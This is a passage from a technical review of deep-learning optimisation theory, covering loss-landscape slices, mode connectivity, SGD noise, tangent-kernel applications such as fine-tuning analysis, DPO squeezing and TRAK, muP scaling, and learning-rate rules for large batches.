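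Even after rescaling, a slice shows only two dimensions of a surface that has millions. The curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so a bowl-shaped slice shows only that this average is positive. Consider a point where the gradient of a million-weight network is zero, with a curvature of 1,000 along 100 of the Hessian's eigenvectors and −0.02 along the other 999,900. The average curvature is 0.08, and almost every random slice looks like a bowl with its lowest point at the centre, even though the loss falls along 99.99% of the eigenvectors.

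Li and colleagues pointed out this problem and looked for hidden negative curvature by comparing the smallest eigenvalue with the largest. In a convex-looking region around one network, the negative eigenvalues were less than 1% of the size of the positive ones. The million-weight example would also pass this check, because its ratio is 0.002%.

Dips and ridges in a slice are more trustworthy than apparent convexity, since any non-convexity in the slice must also exist in the full surface. This makes slices useful for comparing architectures. For networks of 56 and 110 layers, the slices were jagged without skip connections, which carry a signal past some of the layers, and smooth with them. SGD also failed to train a 156-layer network without skip connections.

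Researchers still use random slices. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) plots the loss in nine random planes for networks that learn to solve physical equations. The loss looked convex near the solution and had saddle points, from which it rises in some directions and falls in others, around the random starting weights. The saddle points must be real, but the convexity may be an effect of averaging the curvature over many directions.

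Random planes are useless for drawing the training path, because in a network with a billion weights, a random plane contains about two billionths of the squared length of any given move.

### The straight line from start to finish

An older kind of picture plots the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained weights. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily along this line in several networks, and took this as a sign that the tasks were fairly easy to optimise.

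*What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) tested whether the shape of the loss along the line is related to how well training went. With the same two-hidden-layer network and the same optimiser, the loss fell steadily for handwritten digits but rose over a high barrier for a data set of spirals. Vlaar and Frankle then changed one aspect of training at a time for image classifiers, and the table gives four of the results. Some of the barriers appeared only when they moved a single block of layers along its line and kept the other layers at their trained values.

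| Change in training | Barriers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a network trained on a larger image set | None | Better |
| Use less training data | None, or lower | Worse |
| Start from a network trained on random labels, without weight decay | Higher | Worse |
| Use a deeper network | Higher | Better |

Higher barriers went with better accuracy in one case and worse accuracy in another. Vlaar and Frankle also restarted training from the top of a barrier. The loss there was higher than at the random start, but training was faster and reached a higher test accuracy.

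*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) found that a steady fall in loss along the line is not a stable property of training. It also found that where the steady fall occurs, it occurs on lines from unrelated random starting points to the trained weights too, so it is not specific to the path that training took, either.

### Valleys that connect

A plot of the loss along a straight line can show a barrier that is easy to go around. In the one-unit network from the first section, the midpoint between two exact solutions fits badly, but the loss is zero all along the curve $aw = 6$ that connects them.

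Two groups found that curved paths of low loss connect separately trained solutions of large networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts. For one architecture, the test error at the middle of the straight line between the two solutions was 90% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. They then looked for a path made of two straight segments joined at a bend. They repeatedly picked a random point on the path, computed the gradient of the loss there, and moved the bend to reduce the loss. Along the resulting path, the training loss and test error were nearly constant.

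Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one end point with those of a network 40% of the way along the path, and this worked as well as averaging the predictions of the two end points. The network on the path had therefore learned something different from the one at the end, so the path is not just a series of rescalings of one network.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently used a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of points between two solutions and pushed each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so the points could not slide back to the ends. The training loss along the final chain stayed close to its value at the two solutions, and the test error rose slightly. They concluded that the solutions are better seen as points in one connected low-loss region than as the bottoms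 of separate valleys.

Whether the solutions look isolated depends on which plane we plot. Garipov and colleagues plot the same loss surface in two planes. The first passes through three trained networks and shows three separate basins. The second passes through two of those networks and the bend in a curved path between them, and it shows a region of low loss connecting the two.

Extra weights help create such corridors. Suppose a model outputs $ab$ and the correct answer is 6. Both $(2, 3)$ and $(-2, -3)$ fit exactly, but every path between them passes through a point where $a = 0$, so the output is 0 and the loss is 18. If we add a second pair of weights, so that the output is $ab + cd$, we can get from one solution to the other with zero loss throughout. We lower $a$ to 0 while raising $cd$ from 0 to 6, change $b$ from 3 to $-3$, and then lower $a$ to $-2$ while returning $cd$ to 0. Huang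 and Deng describe a proof that, in sufficiently large networks with activation functions such as ReLU, all the weight settings with a loss below any given level form a single connected region.

A point with zero gradient is also less likely to be a minimum in high dimensions. If a network had 100 weights and the sign of each curvature were an independent coin flip, such a point would be a minimum with a probability of about 1 in $10^{30}$. Otherwise, the loss would fall in at least one direction. Huang and Deng report more careful versions of this argument from the physics of disordered materials, but note that nobody has verified the assumptions behind them for practical networks.

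### Does SGD cross barriers?

Connected minima undermine part of the argument about hopping. The escape times for both Brownian and Lévy noise assume that a wall surrounds each valley. If a low-loss path leads out, the weights have no height to climb and no width to jump, so a network can leave a region without help from heavy tails. However, SGD does not necessarily follow such a path.

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain why training usually stays in one basin anyway. They found that curvature rises along low-loss paths leading away from a minimum, and that noise then pushes the weights back even where the loss on the path is flat.

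In a simple model, the loss near a path of minima is $\tfrac12 h(s)\sum_i y_i^2$, where $s$ is the position along the path, $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the positions across it, and $h(s)$ is the curvature across it. The loss is zero everywhere on the path. But noise keeps the $y_i$ away from zero, which gives the loss a slope of $\tfrac12 h'(s)\sum_i y_i^2$ along the path, so gradient descent moves towards lower curvature. If $h$ rises by 1 per unit of distance and each $y_i$ is about 0.1, the slope is 0.005 for one cross direction and 50 for 10,000 of them. A plot of the loss along the path would be flat and would not show this slope.

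*A Walk with SGD* (2018) tested for barriers more directly by computing the loss over the whole training set at points on the line between the weights before and after each step. For most of training, SGD did not cross any significant number of barriers. The lowest loss on a line was often between its endpoints, as if the weights were bouncing between the walls of a valley. The height of the valley floor rose and fell from step to step, but SGD avoided these bumps by staying above the floor. The test would detect the crossings in the Lévy model, where the weights cross a wall in a single step, but it would miss a climb spread over many steps.

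Noise can carry a network over a barrier in some settings. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. A three-layer network was stuck in a local minimum where its weights had a simpler structure than in the best solution. With the batch size fixed at 64 and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, the logarithm of the escape time was almost exactly proportional to the change in the ratio of batch size to learning rate ($R^2$ = 0.991). This exponential relationship is what Brownian noise predicts, whereas the jump model predicts a power law.

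The barrier on the lowest path out was only about 0.003 high. The escape times implied a far higher barrier, so the weights evidently did not take that path. Because escape time depends exponentially on barrier height, a prediction based on a plot of the lowest path would have been far too short.

### Gradients point across the valley, but learning happens along it

High-dimensional training might still be easy to picture if the important motion took place in a few directions, and Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found evidence that it does in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. When a network sorts inputs into ten classes, the Hessian of the loss usually has about ten large eigenvalues, and the rest are close to zero. They measured how much of the gradient's squared length lies in the directions of the ten largest eigenvalues. For a random vector in a network with a million weights,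 this share would be about 0.00001. For the gradient in fully connected and convolutional image classifiers, it started small and quickly rose to nearly 1.

The space formed by these ten directions also changed little after about the first 100 steps, although the directions could rotate within it. The space formed by the next ten kept changing. Gur-Ari and colleagues reasoned that a small step along the gradient reduces the loss by about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. They concluded that if nearly all of that length lies in ten directions, training in those directions alone should work almost as well.

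Song and colleagues tested this in 2024 by removing part of each update, as *BSFA* (2025) describes, and found that learning happens outside the sharpest directions. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports the same result. After a period of ordinary SGD, keeping only the part of each update in the sharpest directions stopped the loss from falling. Keeping only the rest, a small fraction of the gradient, gave the same training loss as ordinary SGD.

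The narrow valley from the first section, with loss $\tfrac12(100\,\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$, shows how this can happen. Suppose noise keeps $\theta_1$ at about 0.05 from the floor, while $\theta_2$ still has to fall from 1 to 0. The gradient is 5 across the valley and 1 along it, so 96% of its squared length points across. But being off the floor adds only 0.125 to the loss, while the remaining distance along the valley adds 0.5. Steps across the valley reduce the loss, as Gur-Ari and colleagues calculated, but noise in later batches raises it again, so the lasting progress comes from steps along the valley.

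With full-batch gradient descent at a low learning rate, $\theta_1$ would shrink to almost zero and the gradient would point along the valley. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gradient likewise moved out of the sharpest directions when training switched to full batches, and back into them when small batches resumed. The concentration that Gur-Ari and colleagues found therefore comes largely from noise.

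The sharpest directions still affect whether training is stable. In *BSFA*'s experiments, rescaling the updates in those directions changed how smoothly training went but had little effect on its speed, while rescaling the other updates changed the speed a lot. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* also trained networks without the sharpest directions from the first step, and the loss often diverged at larger learning rates.

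*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same division when several machines train copies of a network separately and regularly average their weights. The part of the averaged update outside the sharpest directions accounted for most of the training progress.

A landscape picture draws attention to steep walls, which account for most of the gradient but little of the progress. Most of the progress comes from a very large number of directions with small slopes and curvatures, and a plot of two or three directions would not show it.

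### What each theory leaves out

The NTK avoids these problems by describing the network's outputs instead of its individual weights. Take two very wide tanh networks with different random starting weights. Their outputs follow the same equation, but the changes in their weights are nearly perpendicular, because the direction in which each weight moves depends on the random weights around it. The average over all the weights is predictable even though the movement of any one weight has no meaning on its own. Simon and colleagues argue that a good theory should give up this kind of detail, just as a map is useful only because it leaves most things out. The drawback is that the theory offers no picture of the path through parameter space.

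Escape theory models the weights themselves, but usually only one or two of them. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), for example, uses a model with two weights and two valleys, one flatter than the other, and calculates the average time to cross between them along a single coordinate. In this model, SGD noise effectively deepens the flatter valley and raises the sharper one, so the weights spend more time in the flatter one.

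A calculation along one coordinate leaves out the paths around a wall and the combined push from thousands of other directions. Wang and Rhee's theorem on clipped heavy-tailed noise allows any number of weights but assumes separate valleys. The theorem might apply to a network with connected minima if rising curvature confines the weights as strongly as walls would, but nobody has derived escape times for jumps in that case.

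## What has the tangent kernel been used for in practice?

Almost nobody trains the kind of network that the frozen-kernel theory describes, but the kernel itself can be computed for any network. It is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at two inputs, and it measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output at the other. Researchers therefore compute the empirical NTK of partly or fully trained networks and use it to study particular examples, loss terms or features. Only some of these uses require the kernel to stay fixed.

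### The cost of computing the kernel

Forming the kernel directly requires the gradient of every output at every input with respect to every weight. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) calculates the memory needed for a language model with 100 million weights, 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs per input. The gradients have $1{,}000 \times 100 \times 10^8 = 10^{13}$ entries and take up 40,000 GB at four bytes each. Storing the gradients is the obstacle, since the kernel itself has only $(1{,}000 \times 100)^2 = 10^{10}$ entries, or 40 GB.

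One solution is to multiply vectors by the kernel without storing the kernel or the table of gradients, $J$. The kernel is $JJ^\top$, so standard software can multiply a vector by $J^\top$ and then by $J$. The largest intermediate result has one number per weight, which takes 0.4 GB here. Lanczos iteration approximates the top $k$ eigenvectors from about $2k$ such products.

Another solution is to multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to, say, 10,000 numbers. This random projection roughly preserves inner products, with a typical error of about 0.01 for two gradients of length 1, and it shrinks the table from 40,000 GB to 4 GB. Many researchers also save memory by including only one layer's weights or a few of the outputs.

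### Fine-tuning as a small change

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower task, often with few examples. It may be close to the lazy regime because the outputs do not have to change much, as when the two-weight network's output went from 100 to 101.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether kernel regression with the NTK of a pretrained model predicts as well as the fine-tuned model. They used RoBERTa-base, a language model with over 100 million weights, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. They turned each task into filling in a blank. For film reviews, they added "It was ___" to the review and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The table gives the test accuracy on four of the tasks with 64 examples per class.

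| Task | Fine-tuning with SGD | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| What is a news story about? | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| What type of question is this? | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 77.3% | 65.5% |

Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel consistently matched fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, counting a match as at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance. The gradients at the pretrained weights therefore contain enough information to solve these tasks, but fine-tuning could still take a different path. To test this, they also checked whether the tangent approximation reproduced the fine-tuned model and whether the kernel stayed the same, and 8 tasks consistently passed. The thresholds were loose, since the tangent approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the average relative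 change in the kernel's entries only had to stay below 2. The results are decent evidence that fine-tuning on these tasks is nearly linear, but weaker evidence that the kernel stays fixed.

How the task was presented also mattered. When a new output layer replaced the blank, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was otherwise 3 points. The paper's theory may explain this. It assumes that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task when it is worded suitably, and the paper proves that fine-tuning a very wide model then hardly changes its gradients. A poor prompt violates this assumption, and the prompt for the question-type task was only a blank and a colon.

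Language models are usually trained with Adam, whose updates the ordinary tangent kernel does not describe. Early in training with a small learning rate, Adam changes every weight by about the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues prove that the kernel for this case is $\nabla f(x) \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla f(x'))$. They also cite work by Littwin and Yang showing that no kernel describes the later stages of Adam training when the batch is large.

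The kernel view also offers an explanation for why LoRA works. LoRA is a popular fine-tuning method that trains few parameters. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction $BA$, where $B$ has $k$ columns and $A$ has $k$ rows. $B$ starts random and $A$ starts at zero. The gradient for $A$ is then a random projection of the gradient for $W$, so for large enough $k$ the kernel is almost the same as in full fine-tuning. For $k = 8$, a common choice, one matrix's contribution to the kernel can be off by about 50%, but if 24 matrices contribute equally, their errors partly cancel, leaving a total error of about 10%. This explanation applies only where fine-tuning is close to linear. Malladi and colleagues tested one model on small classification tasks, so it is unclear how far the explanation extends to long fine-tuning runs of large models.

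### How learning one answer changes the others

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply the kernel to one training step at a time. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities $\pi$. If one step of SGD trains the model to answer $y$ to an input $x$, the log-probabilities at another input $x'$ change by

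$$\Delta \log \pi(x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y).$$

The vector $G$ is the error at $x$, which is the predicted probabilities minus a target that is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The empirical NTK, $K$, converts this error into changes in the logits at $x'$, and $A$ adjusts these so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The formula leaves out only terms of order $\eta^2$, so it holds for any smooth network if the steps are small. To explain a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable, a weaker condition than a frozen kernel.

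The formula predicts that training on an answer raises the probability of similar answers, for which $K$ is large. It also predicts that training lowers the probability of all other answers, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 examples and tracked several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Rephrased versions of the correct answer became more likely at first and then less likely, while random strings of words became steadily less likely. Both results fit the predictions, although Ren and Sutherland mostly judged similarity by the kind of text instead of computing the kernel.

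Throughout training, the model assigned increasing probability to answering one training question with the correct answer to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why fine-tuning makes some kinds of hallucination worse, since the model could answer one question with phrases it learned from another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer account of the same analysis, describes this explanation as hypothetical.

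The most useful application concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Researchers had noticed that long DPO training often makes both responses less likely. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a step of gradient descent pushes the third one down. If the step acts directly on the logits with a learning rate of 1, they change by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, and the probabilities become 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second token loses more than half of its probability, although the step did not target it, and the most likely token gains all the probability that the other two lose. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

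In their experiments, the log-probability of the sequence made of the model's most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while every other response they tracked became less likely. The effect is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely, so before DPO they trained on both responses to make the rejected one more likely. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT picked the resulting model's responses over the standard method's 69% of the time, and Claude 3 did so 60% of the time. After six epochs the figures were 67% and 54%.

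Later papers build on this analysis. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to errors that grow quickly along directions of high curvature, and proposes an optimiser that penalises curvature in the output layer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the formula to study why models refuse harmless requests. It considers only the first token of each response and approximates the calculation to fit in GPU memory.

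### Tracing a prediction back to the training data

Data attribution estimates how a model's prediction would change if some training examples were missing. The most direct method, called datamodels, trains the model on thousands of random subsets of the data and fits a linear formula to the results. This takes far too much compute for large models. An older shortcut, the influence function, estimates the effect of an example from its gradient and the inverse of the Hessian, but it often predicts poorly for neural networks.

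Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, replace the trained network with its tangent approximation at the final weights. For a classifier, this is logistic regression, with the gradient for each example as its input, and statisticians have long had a formula for the effect of leaving out one example from logistic regression. They shorten the gradients with a random projection and simplify the formula. The score of training example $i$ for a prediction on $z$ is then

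$$\phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i\, (1 - p_i),$$

where $\phi(z)$ and $\phi_i$ are the projected gradients, the matrix $\Phi$ has one row $\phi_i$ per training example, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on example $i$. An example scores highly if its gradient is similar to that of $z$, unusual in the training set, and from an example that the model has not fully learned. They average the two parts of the formula over several trained models, because a single model's predictions depend partly on its random start, and shrink small scores to zero.

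The TRAK paper tested its scores by training models on 100 random halves of the training set and checking how well the scores ranked the models' outputs. On image classifiers and BERT, TRAK matched the accuracy of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

TRAK's tangent approximation only has to describe how the finished model would differ if the training data were slightly different, so the kernel does not need to stay fixed from the start of training. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that TRAK's approximations still introduce large errors, but that its scores can separate examples with large influence from those with little. TRAK is therefore more reliable for finding the most important examples than for estimating how much each one matters.

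Much of the later work tries to reduce storage. The space needed for the projected gradients grows in proportion to their length, and the matrix to invert grows with the square of that length, but shorter projections make the scores worse. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and Xu, 2026) compresses each projected gradient further by writing it as a product of smaller matrices. On models with up to 70 billion weights and data sets of up to 3.8 million examples, it used up to 20 times less storage than an earlier method, with the same or better quality. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses a simplified version to find which training documents make a model less safe. It leaves out the inverse matrix because it only needs to rank the documents.

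### Balancing the terms of a physics loss

A physics-informed network learns to solve a differential equation. Its loss has one term for how badly the network violates the equation and another for how far its outputs are from the required boundary values. The tangent kernel explains why these terms can train at very different speeds.

Suppose the equation involves the second derivative $u''$ of the network's output $u$, and one of the network's features is $a\sin(10x)$. The slope of $u$ with respect to $a$ is $\sin(10x)$, but the slope of $u''$ is $-100\sin(10x)$. Kernel entries are products of two slopes, so those for the equation are 10,000 times as large as those for the boundary. If the largest eigenvalues are 10,000 for the equation and 1 for the boundary, the learning rate has to stay below 0.0002. At 0.0001, the network satisfies the equation almost immediately but with the wrong boundary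 values, and the error at the boundary takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value.

In 2020, Wang, Yu and Perdikaris proposed multiplying each loss term by the sum of all the kernel's eigenvalues divided by the sum of the eigenvalues for that term. In the example, this multiplies the boundary term by about 10,000 and leaves the equation term almost unchanged, so both errors shrink at the same speed. The sum of a kernel's eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared lengths of the gradients, so the method does not require computing the full kernel. It greatly reduced the error on a wave equation that the same network failed to solve without it.

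The proof that the kernel stays fixed in the infinite-width limit covers only a simple linear equation. If an equation has a term such as $u^2$, the gradient of that term is $2u\nabla u$, which changes with the solution even in an infinitely wide network. Engineers can recompute the weights on the loss terms during training, so the kernel only has to be roughly right until the next update. The method equalises the average learning speeds of the terms, but the network may still learn some error patterns within a term very slowly.

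### Reading features from the kernel

Interpretability researchers usually look for the features that a trained network uses internally in its activations. Lin looks at the eigenvectors of the empirical NTK instead. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every input in a data set, so we can compare it with any known property of the inputs. If an eigenvector has a large eigenvalue, small changes to the weights can easily shift the network's outputs in that pattern.

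In one experiment, a small network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 29. Researchers already knew that such networks solve the task by representing numbers as sine and cosine waves. The network's tangent kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues, the number of waves in two families of 28. The eigenvectors in one group overlapped with the waves for the first number by 27.5 out of a possible 28. The other group overlapped with the waves for the sum by 26.5, compared with 1.8 for random directions. Only the overlap with the sum is evidence of learning, because the first group was already present in the untrained network and reflects how the inputs are encoded. The overlap with the sum grew during training, fastest around the time the network began to generalise.

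Lin also tested Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, on 1,024 passages from children's stories, looking for directions that detect 14 grammatical properties of the next word, such as whether it is a noun. The best eigenvector beat the best direction from PCA of the activations on 13 of the 14. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the eigenvector scored 0.994 for nouns, compared with 0.964 for PCA, and 0.799 for plurals, compared with 0.718. Most of the margins were small, and each score is for the best of hundreds of candidate directions.

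None of these networks is in the lazy regime, so NTK theory gives no reason to expect the method to work. Lin describes the idea as speculation that extends the theory far beyond where it is valid. Lin tried it because researchers have few exact theories of deep learning and no principled way to choose candidate features. Lin notes that the results are only correlations, since the experiments did not test whether changing a feature found this way changes what the network does.

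### Scaling rules for large networks

The theory's biggest effect on how engineers train large models probably came from its failure to describe feature learning. Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrisation (muP) follows from the single requirement that each training step change every layer's activations by an amount that does not depend on the width.

For the last hidden layer, this is the choice between the two infinite-width limits. In a network with $n$ units in each hidden layer, the standard setup starts the output weights at a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which leads to the lazy regime. muP starts them at $1/n$ to avoid this.

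Each layer's learning rate depends on how the weight changes add up at a unit. Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$. A unit in a later hidden layer or the output layer sums $n$ inputs, where $n$ is the network's width. The changes reinforce each other, so the unit's activation changes by about $n\eta$, and $\eta$ has to shrink as $1/n$ to keep that change from growing with width. A unit in the first layer sums a fixed number of input coordinates, so its learning rate can stay the same. With plain SGD, the size of each weight change also depends on the gradient, which is about $1/n$ for the input and hidden weights. The table shows how each quantity scales with width.

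| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size at the start | constant | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n$ |
| Learning rate, Adam | constant | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |
| Learning rate, SGD | $n$ | constant | $1/n$ |

muP also requires a change to attention in transformers. Attention compares tokens by taking inner products of vectors, and normally divides the result by the square root of the vectors' dimension. This is the right scale for random vectors, but training makes the vectors correlated, so muP divides by the dimension itself.

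In the standard setup, every layer has the same learning rate. With Adam, a rate low enough for the hidden layers of a very wide network hardly changes the input layer, so the best rate shifts with width and engineers have to find it again for each model size. With muP, training approaches a fixed limit as the width grows, so the best rate should settle too. An engineer could tune a network of width 256 and then train one of width 8,192 by dividing the learning rates of the hidden and output layers by 32.

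Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this in 2022 in *Tensor Programs V*. They tuned a model with 13 million weights and used the same settings to train a version of BERT with 350 million. It beat the published results for that model, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training the large model once. They also used settings from a model with 40 million weights to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. That tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The second comparison shows that the settings still worked well in a model more than 100 times larger, though neither comparison shows that the transferred settings were the best possible.

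Simon and colleagues cite this kind of transfer as one way theory has begun to help practitioners, though they say theory still plays little part in everyday training. The derivation above covers only width. Deeper networks need another factor to keep the layers' combined contribution from growing, and the best batch size and training length can change with model size. The best regularisation strength, such as the amount of weight decay, does not transfer reliably because it depends on how large the model is relative to its data. The small model also has to be wide enough to behave like the limit. The scaling rules do not predict the best learning rate, so practitioners still have to find it by trial and error on the small model.

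## What has the study of gradient noise changed in practice?

Training a network across many machines requires large batches, because each machine processes its own share of the examples. Engineers who enlarge the batch must decide how to set the learning rate. Theorists justify the two best-known scaling rules for this, one for SGD and one for Adam, with models in which the gradient noise has finite variance.

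### The linear rule for SGD

Suppose SGD takes four steps at a learning rate of 0.1 on batches of 32 examples, with gradients $g_1$ to $g_4$. If the weights move so little that the full gradient stays nearly the same, the total movement is

$$-0.1\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4) = -0.4 \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4}{4}.$$

The fraction on the right is the gradient for the merged batch of 128 examples. One step at a learning rate of 0.4 on the merged batch therefore replaces the four small steps. The linear scaling rule generalises this by multiplying the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size and keeping the number of passes through the data the same. The SDE gives the same rule, because the strength of its noise depends only on the ratio $\eta/S$. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call this ratio the temperature.

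Practitioners found the linear scaling rule by experiment, in papers from 2014 and 2017, before anyone derived it from an SDE. The theory did help settle an argument over a rival proposal from 2017, which was to scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Under that proposal, increasing the batch from 32 to 128 raises the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2. This keeps the noise variance in a single step the same, since $0.2^2/128 = 0.1^2/32$. But one step now replaces four, so the accumulated noise variance falls to a quarter and the movement along the gradient falls to half. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, credit the continuous-time view with identifying the correct rule for SGD.

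The success of the linear rule is not evidence that gradient noise is Gaussian, because the four-batch calculation assumes nothing about the noise's distribution. Li and colleagues, whose SDE simulation appeared in the first section, construct an example in which the rule holds at every batch size even though non-Gaussian noise keeps SGD away from the SDE. Smith and colleagues warn that the rule may fail if the noise is heavy-tailed. Both can be right, because the rule needs the gradient to stay nearly constant over the steps it merges, and one large jump from heavy-tailed noise can change the gradient a lot.

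### The critical batch size

The one-weight model from the first section, with curvature 1, shows how the rule fails. Its noise variance is $1/S$, so the weight's long-run variance is $\eta/(S(2-\eta))$. The SDE predicts 0.05 for every row of the table.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.083 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
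| 20 | 2.0 | grows without limit |

The learning rate cannot exceed 2 divided by the sharpness, so the linear rule fails once the batch size is large enough. Smith and colleagues distinguish a noise-dominated regime, in which the best learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size, from a curvature-dominated regime, in which it stays near the stability limit. The boundary between these regimes is one way to understand the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches no longer reduce the number of steps proportionally. Training on larger batches then takes more computation for little gain in speed.

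Smith and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, searching for the best learning rate at each batch size. The test accuracy of plain SGD did not change up to a batch size of 512, then fell. Momentum made no difference below 512 and helped above it. The theory predicts this because, in the noise-dominated regime, momentum of 0.9 only multiplies the effective learning rate by ten, which tuning can do anyway. The critical batch size tends to rise with the length of training. They note that a very short run may be curvature-dominated at every batch size, while an extremely long run may be noise-dominated at any batch size below the full training set.

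Large batches also reduced test accuracy when trained for as many steps as small ones. After 9,725 steps, test accuracy was 94.9% with batches of 2,048 and 92.5% with batches of 16,384, although large batches reached lower training losses. Smith and colleagues then trained for 128 times as long with the batch size fixed at 64. The learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell 16-fold, but the one that gave the best test accuracy only halved. That halving roughly matches their earlier conjecture that the best temperature early in training would not depend on the length of the run.

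Li and colleagues found a way to predict where the linear rule will fail from a single run. Let $G$ be the squared length of the full gradient and $N$ the total variance of the batch gradient. The average squared length of a batch gradient is $G + N$, but the SDE counts only $N$, because over a very short time the noise is much larger than the drift. Enlarging the batch shrinks $N$ and leaves $G$ alone, so the SDE misses a growing share of each step. For networks whose outputs do not change when the weights are rescaled, a property that normalisation layers can provide, they proved that the rule must fail once the batch grows by a factor of more than about

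$$2\left(1 + \frac{N}{G}\right),$$

with $N$ and $G$ measured after the loss has levelled off. If $N$ is nine times $G$ at a batch size of 128, the limit is a factor of 20, or a batch size of 2,560.

The 2 in the formula is a tolerance they chose because it worked well in their experiments. The theorem concerns the sizes of the weights, gradients and noise, not test accuracy, but accuracy also dropped close to the predicted limit in three image classifiers. For one of them, they predicted failure at a batch size of 1,024, and the simulated SDE followed the same path as SGD at 128 but not at 1,024. This is probably the most useful prediction from the SDE for plain SGD, since one run that takes little compute can rule out a range of runs that take much more.

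### The square-root rule for Adam

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If noise dominates, this size is roughly the standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, so each step moves the weight by about $\eta g/\sigma$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the batch gradient. Over four steps, the drift adds up to $4\eta \bar g/\sigma$, where $\bar g$ is the full gradient, and the noise variance adds up to $4\eta^2$.

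A batch four times as large halves the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gradient noise. One step at a learning rate of $2\eta$ then has a drift of $2\eta\bar g/(\sigma/2) = 4\eta\bar g/\sigma$ and a noise variance of $(2\eta)^2 = 4\eta^2$, the same as four steps at a learning rate of $\eta$ with the original batch size. The learning rate for Adam should therefore grow with the square root of the batch size.

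Malladi and colleagues derived an SDE for Adam and proved that the rule keeps it unchanged. Another group had already found the rule by experiment for a relative of Adam, but Malladi and colleagues also worked out how to change Adam's other settings. Adam's running averages should discount old gradients faster when there are fewer steps. If a new gradient normally counts for 10% of the average, it should count for 40% after a fourfold increase in batch size. Starting from 10%, this adjustment stops making sense beyond a tenfold increase, since the share cannot exceed 100%.

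In experiments on CIFAR-10, increasing the batch size from 256 to 8,192 changed test accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. In larger tests, accuracy on ImageNet differed by at most 1.5 points, and the perplexity of language models, a measure of how badly they predict text, differed by at most 0.5. The proof requires noise that is much stronger than the gradient and has finite moments of every order, which rules out power-law tails.

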